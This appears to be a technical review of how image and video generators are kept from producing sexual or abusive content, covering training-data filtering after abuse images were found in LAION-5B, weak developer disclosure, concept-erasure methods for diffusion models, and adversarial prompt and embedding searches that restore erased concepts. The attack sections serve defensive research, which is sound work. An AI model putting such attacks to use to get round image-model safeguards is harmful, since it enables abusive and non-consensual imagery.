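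LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION had compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. Many of the removed links were probably already dead. A stricter edition also leaves out images with an NSFW score above 0.45, bringing the total removed to 176 million, or 3% of the original collection.

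Most of the matches with known abuse images had NSFW scores above 0.99, so even the loose threshold used for Stable Diffusion 2.1 would have excluded most of them, while admitting a good deal of legal adult content. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone could not guarantee a clean dataset and urged other developers to obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel called for these "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had just removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, describing this as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. By then, people had been downloading the first generation of Stable Diffusion for two years. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of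 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had told O'Brien and Hadero when the images came to light.

### How people used each generation

Kamachee and colleagues measured use on Civitai, a website where people share images and modified models. For each model generation, they searched for images using three NSFW terms and counted the user-fine-tuned versions tagged NSFW.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
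|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW threshold for training images | No strict filter | 0.1, then 0.98 for version 2.1 | Not disclosed |
| Text encoder | CLIP | OpenCLIP | CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP |
| Denoiser size (parameters) | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| NSFW image search hits | More than 179,345 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| NSFW-tagged derivative models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW derivatives per ordinary derivative | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

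The true gap in image hits is probably wider, because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search and at least one search for 1.x exceeded that limit. But the totals combine three overlapping searches, so they may count some images more than once.

The last row of the table suggests that filtering had a more modest effect than these figures seem to show. Dividing the number of NSFW derivatives by the ratio of NSFW to ordinary derivatives gives roughly 75,700 ordinary derivatives for 1.x, 27,600 for SDXL and only 930 for 2.x. Compared with 1.x, 2.x has about 200 times fewer NSFW derivatives, but it also has about 80 times fewer ordinary ones, so people hardly used it for anything. If 2.x had as many ordinary derivatives as 1.x and the same ratio as now, it would have about 15,000 NSFW derivatives instead of 186.

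The filter may have caused some of this general unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not generate NSFW content. The scarcity of people in its training data would also have put off users with no interest in such content. But the new text encoder also made old prompts less reliable and removed familiar styles, with little gain in quality. When Podell and colleagues asked people to pick their favourite image from four models, version 1.5 won 7.9% of the time and version 2.1 won 6.7%. Two versions of SDXL won the rest. SDXL had three times as many parameters in its denoiser and restored the old CLIP encoder alongside a new one, so it would have attracted users of every kind under almost any filter.

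Version 2.1 makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to training data. Its final training included most of what the strict filter had excluded from 2.0, yet sexual use of the second generation stayed negligible. The extra training may have been too short to teach the model much, or its potential users may have already returned to 1.x. The counts cannot show which explanation is right because they combine 2.0 and 2.1.

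These counts also measure what people chose to do with a model, not what it can do. Mostaque pointed out at the time that users could fine-tune NSFW content back into 2.0, and the 186 tagged derivatives suggest that a few people tried. Most had no reason to do so while 1.x was freely available. Researchers have to prompt 2.x and count the results to find out what it can draw. An NSFW tag also doesn't indicate abuse, since it covers cartoons and images made with consent as well.

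Kamachee and colleagues accept that architecture and community taste may have contributed, and describe their finding as a strong association. The ratios are the best evidence that filtering itself had some effect, because they partly adjust for a model's general popularity. But they also depend on who kept using 2.x. If people interested in sexual images were the first to leave, the ratio would be low for that reason alone.

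### Wan 2.x, a filtered model in wide sexual use

Evidence from a video model suggests the opposite. Wan 2.x is a family of open-weight video models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to its technical report, the developers scored all the training data for NSFW content and filtered it based on those scores. Kamachee and colleagues compared Wan 2.x with nine other popular open-weight video families by counting search results on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai models.

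Wan accounted for 40% of the results in NSFW Reddit communities but only 16% in general ones. Among derivative models on Civitai and the archive, its share was 62% for NSFW use and 41% for ordinary use. Among finished videos on Civitai, the two shares were nearly equal, at 94% and 91%. Wan is therefore the leading open model for sexual video, partly because it is the leading open model for video in general.

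Alibaba's filter may have been weak. The company's report doesn't state the filter's threshold, its detection rate or how much material the developers removed, and the company did not answer the researchers' questions. A developer can truthfully call a dataset filtered at very different thresholds. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the last stage of 2.1 used the same classifier at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.98, respectively.

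A stricter filter might not have been enough either. Civitai hosts thousands of small LoRA files that improve or specialise video models, including for sexual content, and people make more of them for widely used models. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 could go back to a model that was about as good and had no strict filter. Wan's popularity suggests that people who want to make videos have more reason to stay with it and add whatever is missing by fine-tuning. Filtering may therefore have seemed to work in 2.x because users could switch to an unfiltered model instead of fine-tuning the missing content back in.

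### What developers disclose

Better disclosure would make such comparisons much more informative. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for the ten video model families and wrote to all the developers, but received only a brief reply from the developers of CogVideoX.

| Safeguard | Families with any disclosure | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering NSFW training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence for Wan 2.x; an unspecified procedure for CogVideoX, by email |
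| Safety fine-tuning, unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Testing for NSFW capabilities | 2 of 10 | Adversarial testing for Cosmos; an unspecified procedure for CogVideoX, by email |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Licence terms on non-consensual intimate imagery | 5 of 10 | From a single sentence to two sections |

The most common measure is a licence term, which is almost impossible to enforce once people run a model on their own machines. None of the developers mentioned testing a model after harmful fine-tuning, although much of the misuse involves fine-tuned versions.

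A developer may do more than it reports, and the researchers read only documents in English. For example, Stability AI made two of the ten families, and neither technical report describes data filtering, but a company-wide transparency report covering April 2024 to April 2025 does. The company said it filtered training data with NSFW classifiers, checked a subset of the data against lists of known abuse images, and used fine-tuning to make its models safer. It also reported testing all its generative models with prompts for adult sexual content and finding no problems related to child abuse material. The company's summary gives no filter thresholds and doesn't mention testing the models after harmful fine-tuning.

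### Does one safe model matter while unsafe ones circulate?

A developer might reasonably ask why it should accept the drawbacks of filtering when users can download another company's unfiltered model. The history of Stable Diffusion partly supports this objection. A year after the release of version 2.0, Thiel found that an older version was still the most popular model for explicit imagery. The strict filter in 2.0 seems to have moved users to another model, and there is no evidence that it reduced the total amount of abuse.

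Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that obstacles can reduce harm even when determined people get past them. Many of those who make non-consensual sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, and some will give up if the easiest tool doesn't produce them. The researchers compare this with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They add that early releases shape what users expect and what other developers build, and that the law can more easily target someone who deliberately defeated a safeguard.

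The piracy comparison supports only part of their case. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but a person seeking sexual images of a classmate has no legitimate substitute. Removing search results also makes piracy harder for everyone at once. A filter in one open-weight model doesn't work that way, because once one skilled person has fine-tuned the model and uploaded the result, everyone else only has to download a file.

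The obstacle therefore lasts only if the sites that distribute modified models help maintain it. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users responded by saving more than 5,000 of them and uploading them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. The ban made the models harder to find for a time, which is the kind of benefit Kamachee and colleagues have in mind, but its effect depended heavily on other sites enforcing their own rules.

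The reply is most convincing for new models that are clearly better than anything already available. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.x look increasingly dated, and people in the SDXL study preferred the newer model by a wide margin. If the best open model is hard to misuse, a person who wants realistic abusive images has to accept worse pictures or do extra work. Safeguards on older models no longer matter much once a better open model is easy to misuse. Each major release therefore gives its developer a new chance to make abuse harder, even though the earlier models remain available.

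## How can a trained model be changed so that it no longer draws a concept?

A developer who finds an unwanted concept in a finished model can change the model's weights instead of retraining it. This takes between a few seconds and a few hours. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took about 150,000 GPU hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023).

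The developer has to decide what the model should draw instead. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) could find the right answer for a very small case by training a simple diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with the aeroplanes removed. When asked for an aeroplane, this model drew something unrelated, and it still drew cars and birds well. Retraining Stable Diffusion for such a comparison is too expensive, so most erasure methods name a substitute, such as an ordinary painting in place of a Van Gogh. Others push the model away from the concept without specifying a replacement.

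### Training the denoiser away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, runs the guidance formula in reverse. It fine-tunes the denoiser so that the concept's name shifts the prediction away from the concept instead of towards it:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

Here c is the concept, x_t is the unfinished image at step t, θ* is the frozen original weights, θ is the weights being trained, and η sets how far the target moves away from the concept. If the original denoiser predicts 0.5 with the concept's name and 0.3 without it, the target at η = 1 is 0.3 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

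The method needs no image dataset. The model being trained starts generating an image from the concept's name and stops partway. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that unfinished image twice, once with the name and once without, and the program combines the two predictions into the training target. After 1,000 such updates, the name alone steers the denoiser away from the concept. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from concepts in a similar way during image generation, leaving the weights unchanged.

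The target comes from the relation P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c|x)^η. If the original model is equally likely to draw two images but assigns one twice the probability of matching the concept, then at η = 1 the edited model should draw that image half as often as the other.

The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser, while ESD-u changes everything else. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the cross-attention layers helped to draw a car only if the prompt contained the word "car", but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, helped either way. They therefore recommend ESD-x for removing an artist's style, which people usually request by name. ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. This broader effect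 is a fault when removing a style but an advantage when removing nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Later methods add adversarial prompts to this kind of training, or prepare the model for further fine-tuning.

### Rewriting cross-attention weights by formula

Each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's embedding c by two matrices. The product W_k c, called the key, determines which regions of the image respond to the word, and W_v c, the value, is what the word contributes there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change these matrices without any training. Their method, UCE, takes a set E of embeddings to edit and a set P to preserve, and looks for the matrix W that minimises

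Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The target v_i* is the old matrix's output for a substitute, so v_i* = W_old c*. For a painter's name the substitute might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute.

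A small example shows what the formula does and does not reach. Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the layer's output has two, the first for a painter's style and the second for ordinary painting. The painter's name has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the word "art" has (0, 1, 0). A nickname that the developer has not thought of has (0, 0, 1). With a semicolon between rows, the old matrix is

W_old = [1, 0, 0.8; 0, 1, 0.2]

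so the nickname produces the painter's style almost as strongly as the name does. The developer redirects the name to the output of "art", v* = (0, 1), and lists "art" as preserved.

The second bracket in the solution is now a matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal, which has no inverse because nothing on either list involves the third direction. UCE avoids this by also preserving every axis of the embedding space. If those extra terms have a weight of 0.1, the diagonal becomes 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, and the first bracket becomes [0.1, 0, 0.08; 1, 1.1, 0.02]. Multiplying the first bracket by the inverse of the second gives

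W = [0.09, 0, 0.8; 0.91, 1, 0.2]

| Word | Embedding | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter's name (redirected) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| "Art" (preserved) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Nickname (on neither list) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |

The name now produces an ordinary painting. The nickname works exactly as before because the edit changed only the first column of the matrix. The edit also didn't change the parts of the denoiser that turn the output (0.8, 0.2) into brushstrokes.

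Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and those of related words overlap. If a second painter's name has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), its output shifts by 55% of the distance from the first name's old output to "art", even though it is not on the edit list. This overlap helps erase close synonyms but also damages related concepts that should be kept. Adding the second painter to the preserved list cuts the shift to 29%, but least squares spreads the error over everything on the lists, so the first name moves only 75% of the way instead of 91%, and "art" itself shifts by 21% in the opposite direction.

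In tests on Stable Diffusion, UCE erased single objects with little damage to others. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, and a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, with no loss on the other nine. UCE worked less well against synonyms. When Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied it to the ten CIFAR-10 classes in *MACE*, a classifier still recognised the erased class in 13.5% of images when the prompt used its name and 23.2% when it used a synonym. For aeroplanes the figures were 40.3% and 49.8%.

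Two methods modify the closed-form approach. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the edit from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising, and aims to cover more ways of asking for a concept than the listed prompts do. *Empty SPACE* (2026) applies a closed-form update repeatedly to obtain a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

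### Erasing a hundred concepts

UCE can edit many concepts in one calculation, but erasing too many damages the model's other images. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, the FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. With 500 erased, it rose to 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

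Lu, Wang and colleagues measured an FID of 77.7 after UCE had erased only 100 artists. The FID was probably this high because they listed only 100 artists to preserve. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues listed 900, and their tests had already shown that other artists' styles suffer when the list is short.

MACE, the method that Lu, Wang and colleagues propose, has three steps, the first of which deals with the words around the concept's name. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of an airplane" the embedding of "photo" also contains information about the aeroplane. The researchers still got a picture of a puppy after they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt. MACE therefore solves a least-squares problem like UCE's, but redirects the neighbouring words. The key for "photo" in a prompt about an aeroplane becomes the key that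 "photo" would have in a prompt about the sky.

The next step deals with the name itself. The program generates eight images of the concept, marks the region M where it appears, and trains a small LoRA module to reduce

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map for a word of the name, showing how strongly each part of the image responds to it, and ⊙ multiplies the two point by point. The sum runs over the words of the name and the layers. Training concentrates on the later part of denoising. The early steps settle only that the picture will be a face, and changing them to erase Bill Clinton would also affect Bill Murray.

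MACE gives each concept its own module, but a hundred modules added together would interfere with one another. It therefore solves one more least-squares problem to find a single matrix that gives each erased name the output its own module would give and leaves a preserved set unchanged. With 100 celebrities erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face recogniser identified them in 4.3% of images, down from 96.5%. It still identified 84.6% of 100 other celebrities, down from 93.9%. A version that combined the modules by weighted average and trained on all denoising steps equally left only 32.2% of the other celebrities recognisable.

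Lu, Wang and colleagues also erased four words for nudity and sexual content, then ran I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They used a detector to count exposed body parts in the resulting images.

| Model | Exposed body parts | FID on ordinary prompts | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 586 | 14.87 | 31.53 |
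| 1.4 with ESD-x | 315 | 14.41 | 30.69 |
| 1.4 with UCE | 182 | 14.07 | 30.85 |
| 1.4 with ESD-u | 123 | 15.10 | 30.21 |
| 1.4 with MACE | 111 | 13.42 | 29.41 |

ESD-u reduced nudity far more than ESD-x, as its designers expected. MACE had the lowest nudity count but also the lowest CLIP score, so its pictures follow harmless prompts a little less closely. All four edits reduced nudity more than filtering the training data did for Stable Diffusion 2.1, although Stability AI had loosened the filter for that version. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tested the more strictly filtered version 2.0 on the same prompts and found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

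### Changing only the most relevant weights

The cross-attention layers are an obvious place to edit because text enters there. Fan and colleagues let the model's own gradients choose the place. Their method, SalUn (short for saliency unlearning), measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on images of the concept. It then trains only the weights for which that effect is large:

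m_i = 1 if |∂ℓ_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, otherwise 0

θ_new = θ_old + m ⊙ Δθ

Here ℓ_f is the error on the images to forget, γ is a threshold and Δθ is the change that training would make to the weights. If four weights have gradients of 0.9, 0.4, 0.02 and 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1, only the first two can change.

The mask only selects which weights to change, so SalUn also needs a training objective. For image generators, it uses a form of deliberate mislabelling in which the denoiser learns to respond to the concept's prompt as it would to a different one, such as a prompt for a clothed person. Ordinary images in the training set help preserve the model's ability to draw everything else. Fan and colleagues report that this almost completely stopped Stable Diffusion from producing nudity on the I2P prompts.

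### Making the images themselves less likely

ESD and the closed-form edits start from the words for a concept. Gradient ascent starts from pictures of it. Normal training adjusts the weights to lower the denoising error, and gradient ascent takes the same step with the sign reversed:

θ ← θ + η ∇ℓ(θ; D_f)

where D_f is the set of images to forget and η is now the size of the step. The model becomes worse at removing noise from such images, and therefore less likely to arrive at one.

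Maximising the model's error on a concept has no natural stopping point, because the error can always grow. Pushing it higher can also damage other concepts, since the weights that help to draw an aeroplane also help to draw birds and sky. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Fan and colleagues, gradient ascent removed the aeroplanes but also spoiled the other classes. Fine-tuning on only the other nine classes preserved them but did not remove the aeroplanes.

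Task vectors reach a similar goal without driving an error upwards. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept, so that it draws the concept better than before, and treats the change in the weights as a direction. Subtracting that direction from the original gives the edited model:

θ_new = θ_old − α (θ_concept − θ_old)

If fine-tuning on the concept moves a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, the edited weight at α = 1 is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. The fine-tuning is stable because it is ordinary training, and the developer can try several values of α without training again. A larger α erases more of the concept, but also more of anything else the model uses those weights for.

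### Training on pairs of unsafe and safe images

Unsafe pictures also contain harmless things, so a model that learns to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest may also lose the ability to draw women and forests. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving the model a second picture that differs only in the unwanted part.

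The pairs are made with SDEdit, an existing image-editing technique. The program generates an unsafe image, adds enough noise to blur the details but not the layout, and denoises it again with guidance away from nudity and towards clothing. The result shows the same scene with the woman dressed. Changing the prompt did not work as well, because the background often changed too.

Training then follows preference optimisation, a technique that developers also use to tune language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Let x⁺ be the safe image and x⁻ the unsafe one, both with noise added. For either image, let

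A(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x)‖² − ‖ε − ε_φ(x)‖²

be the amount by which the denoising error has grown since training began, where ε_φ is the original denoiser. The method, DUO, minimises

−log σ(−β [A(x⁺) − A(x⁻)]) + λ ‖ε_φ(x_T) − ε_θ(x_T)‖²

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and λ are fixed weights. The first term rewards the model for becoming worse at the unsafe image than at the safe one. Before training both A values are zero and the term equals 0.69. If the error later grows by 0.01 on the safe image and 0.05 on the unsafe one, then with β = 100 the term falls to 0.02.

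At that point the loss can barely fall further, and the push on the weights is about a twenty-eighth of its initial strength. DUO thus contains a form of gradient ascent that slows down by itself. The second term keeps the prediction for pure noise x_T close to the original model's, because Park and colleagues found that the preference loss alone did not protect the model's other abilities.

They trained LoRA modules for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left out the cross-attention layers so that the change would depend as little as possible on a prompt's wording. One module was enough for nudity, but violence was too varied, so they trained separate modules for blood, suffering, guns and horror and then merged them.

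### What is different in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

UCE can put a fixed vector c into its formula because every cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the same embeddings at every step. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the words and the image patches pass through one transformer together, and each layer updates both. After the first layer, the vector for "Van Gogh" depends on the unfinished picture as well as the prompt, so no single c represents it. The distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u also no longer applies, because these models have no separate cross-attention layers to train or leave alone.

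FLUX also has a second text encoder and a different training objective, flow matching. A straight line x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ joins pure noise x₀ to a finished latent x₁, and the network learns the velocity x₁ − x₀ along it. This velocity equals (x_t − x₀)/t, so a predicted velocity converts directly into predicted noise, and ESD's target keeps its form. ESD can therefore be adapted to FLUX, although Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, conclude that the two are incompatible because ESD works on predicted noise. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes a version of ESD for FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast open-weight model, but it cut the number of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts only from 602 to 419.

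### Methods made for the newer models

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues keep the closed-form approach and move it to the layers of FLUX that first process the text embeddings, before words and image mix. They also replace UCE's compromise between erasing and preserving with two projections. The first finds a substitute for the target embedding c within the space spanned by a set of safe concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix S:

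c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc

The symbol ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. The substitute is the part of the target that the safe concepts can already express. The second projection restricts the change in the weights to directions at right angles to every preserved embedding. If the columns of U₂ are those directions and x = U₂ᵀc is the part of the target that lies along them, then

ΔW = W_old(c* − c) xᵀU₂ᵀ / ‖x‖²

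In the three-dimensional example, with "art" as both the substitute and the preserved word, this moves the painter's name to (0, 1) and leaves "art" unchanged. The nickname still gives (0.8, 0.2), because the guarantee covers only listed words. Dividing by ‖x‖² also means that the weights must change more the closer the target is to a combination of preserved words, and a target that is exactly such a combination cannot be erased this way at all.

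On FLUX, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased the same ten kinds of object that Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues had used. A classifier recognised the requested object in 90.6% of images from the original model, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after double projections. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.2 percentage points with UCE and 0.6 with double projections. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projections again erased more than UCE, with the object recognised in 0.8% of images against 7.8%, but accuracy on other objects fell by 2.4 points. The researchers attribute this loss mainly to position information that the text encoder adds to each word, which the projection does not account for.

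Kumar and colleagues also modify the image model where the text enters it. Their method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that connects the text encoder to the rest of the model with a transcoder. This small network is trained to reproduce the layer's output using many separate features, only 32 of which are active for any one word. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that the concept's name activates and rewires them to give the output of an empty prompt. Training the transcoder takes up to about 100 minutes per model, after which erasing each concept takes about a second.

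Their results show that the tests need reworking as well as the methods. The style classifier from UnlearnCanvas, trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, recognised the requested style in only 2% to 6% of images from four newer models, so the researchers used a vision-language model instead. That model still recognised the style in only 31.8% of unedited FLUX images. After UCE the figure was 32.6%, which gives an "unlearning accuracy" of 67.4% even though UCE removed nothing measurable. BLOCK reduced the figure to 11.4%. For objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE erased more than BLOCK, with the object still recognisable in 15.6% of images against 32.0%, but it did more damage to other objects.

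*FlowErase-RL* instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores finished images and the model is trained to produce images that score higher. For each prompt about nudity, the model generates a group of eight images. A detector rates each one, and the reward is the "neutral" rating minus twice the "sensitive" rating, plus the CLIP similarity between the image and a clean version of the prompt. An image rated 0.9 neutral and 0.1 sensitive gets 0.7 before the CLIP part, and one rated 0.3 and 0.7 gets −1.1. Training makes images that score above the group's average more likely. The method needs no target picture, and the model's internal layout matters much less because the program scores only the finished images.

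Some training batches use harmless prompts and a different reward, which favours images that match the prompt and resemble a stored reference picture. The share of these batches rises when erasure is going well and falls when it slips. This switching was essential for erasing objects. After training to erase petrol pumps, the model still drew them 88.8% as often as before without switching, compared with 0% with it.

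The number of exposed body parts detected in FLUX.1 Schnell's images for the I2P prompts fell from 602 to 53. Two other methods adapted to FLUX, EraseAnything and DVE, left 360 and 201. The count came from a different detector than the one used for the reward, which makes the result more convincing. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts rose from 31.3 to 32.6, but this is weaker evidence of quality because training directly rewarded CLIP similarity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method cut the count from 743 to 29 but damaged image quality much more, raising the FID from 34.9 to 56.4.

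Erasing several objects at once remained difficult even on FLUX. With one object erased, the model drew the others 97.5% as reliably as before, but with five erased, it drew them only 71.3% as reliably. With ten erased, FID on ordinary prompts worsened to 75.1, compared with 43.6 for the unedited model.

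## Do erased concepts come back under adversarial prompts?

Most tests of the erasure methods described so far used prompts that name the concept or, like those in I2P, tend to produce it. Standard methods such as ESD and UCE often fail when a program searches for an input that gets past the edit. Newer methods run such a search while editing the model and block the inputs it finds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, some of them keep the attack success rate below 10%, though their designers tested them only against existing attacks.

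### Three kinds of prompt test

The simplest test is a fixed set of difficult prompts that people or programs wrote in advance, often for a different model. A program with query access can use the picture each prompt produces to choose the next prompt. A program with access to the weights can also use the model's internal calculations to guide its search. It can search for raw embeddings as well as readable text, which gives it many more possible inputs.

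In principle, each kind of test is at least as strong as the one before, since a search can start from the fixed set, but individual search programs are sometimes weaker. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) tested concept ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A prompt search that used the model's weights restored nudity in 27.0% of attempts, while a test without access to the weights succeeded in 88.6%. A defence should therefore face several tests and be judged mainly by its worst result.

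A low score on a fixed set of prompts shows only that those prompts fail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, gave an ESD-edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 a set of prompts that had all produced nudity in the original model. The prompts produced nudity 20.4% of the time unaltered and 76.1% of the time after a search with access to the weights had modified them. Developers can also adjust a method until it passes a public prompt set.

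### Training against the inputs that restore a concept

Adversarial training, a defence researchers first developed for image classifiers, repeatedly searches for an input that restores the erased concept in the current model and trains the model against that input. If the first edit blocks a painter's name but not a nickname, the search can find the nickname and the next update can block it too.

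The best-known early example for image generators is AdvUnlearn, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. It repeatedly adjusts the weights θ to reduce

ℓ_ESD(θ, c′) + γ · E‖ε_θ(x_t, c̃) − ε_θ*(x_t, c̃)‖²

Here c′ is the restoring input that the latest search found, and ℓ_ESD is the usual ESD error, which is small when the model steers away from the concept. The second term penalises any difference between the edited model and the original, θ*, on harmless prompts c̃. E is the average over those prompts, and γ is the weight on the second term. The 243 harmless prompts name everyday objects, and a language model had removed any related to the erased concept.

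Zhang and colleagues added that second term because adversarial training alone badly damaged ordinary images. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways, then attacked each version by using its weights to search for adversarial prompts.

| Version | Part of the model trained | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
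| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

In the denoiser, protecting the harmless prompts removed most of the robustness that adversarial training had added. Moving the same training to the text encoder cut the attack success rate to 21.1% with no further loss of quality. The text encoder has fewer weights than the denoiser, and every typed prompt passes through it. The images still became somewhat worse, with FID rising from 16.7 to 19.3 and the CLIP score falling from 0.311 to 0.290, a larger drop than ESD caused.

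A hardened text encoder can also be moved to another model that uses the same kind of encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the attack success rate from 95.7% to 16.2% without further training. The reduction was smaller in two customised models, from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper and from 83.1% to 43.0% in Protogen.

The protection was also much weaker against a search over raw embeddings. Attack success rose from 2% with text prompts to 28% with embeddings for Van Gogh's style, from 6% to 36% for churches, and from 21.1% to 39.4% for nudity. Saha and colleagues later ran an embedding search against AdvUnlearn and got higher rates: 67.7% for nudity and 91.3% for garbage trucks, compared with the 44% Zhang and colleagues had measured for garbage trucks. Both groups used the same base model and the same class of attack, so a defence's score depends heavily on how the testers set up the attack.

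### AEGIS and the choice of target

Li and colleagues argue that ESD is weak partly because it relies on a single word. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, "nudity" and "naked" lead to similar noise predictions, while "sexual" and "erotic" lead to rather different ones. Erasing "nudity" changed the predictions for the first pair much more than for the second. AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding near the centre of the group of meanings and steers the model away from it. This change alone reduced the attack success rate against ESD from 76.1% to 26.1%.

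The full method also trains against adversarial prompts, as AdvUnlearn does, but it edits the denoiser and uses no harmless prompts. It protects other abilities by keeping the weights close to their original values. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure error and g_r = θ − θ*, the distance the weights have already moved. If the two conflict, meaning that their product g_e · g_r is negative, AEGIS replaces g_e with

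g_e − ω · (g_e · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

Suppose g_e = (1, 0) and g_r = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and ‖g_r‖² is 2, so at ω = 1 the corrected gradient is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). The corrected gradient is perpendicular to g_r, so the next small step no longer moves the weights further from the original. Training starts with ω at zero so that erasure comes first, and raises it as conflicts appear. Without this correction, attacks succeeded 26.2% of the time instead of 8.5%, and image quality was worse.

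AEGIS was less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the same attack restored nudity in 26.8% of attempts and another prompt search did so in 35.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer text encoder and different training data made the concept harder to isolate. Their comparison with AdvUnlearn overstates AEGIS's advantage. It pairs the 64.8% attack success rate of AdvUnlearn's denoiser version with the FID and CLIP scores of its text-encoder version. The text-encoder version's attack success rate is 21.1%, so AEGIS is still ahead, but by much less.

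### PARSE and protected directions

PARSE (Saha and colleagues, July 2026) needs no training. Like UCE, it works on the cross-attention layers, but it removes whole directions from the values, which carry each word's content into the image. To choose the directions, it first measures how every word in the text encoder's vocabulary steers the denoiser. A word goes on the erase list if it steers the denoiser much as the target concept does and its sample images show the target. All other words go on the retain list.

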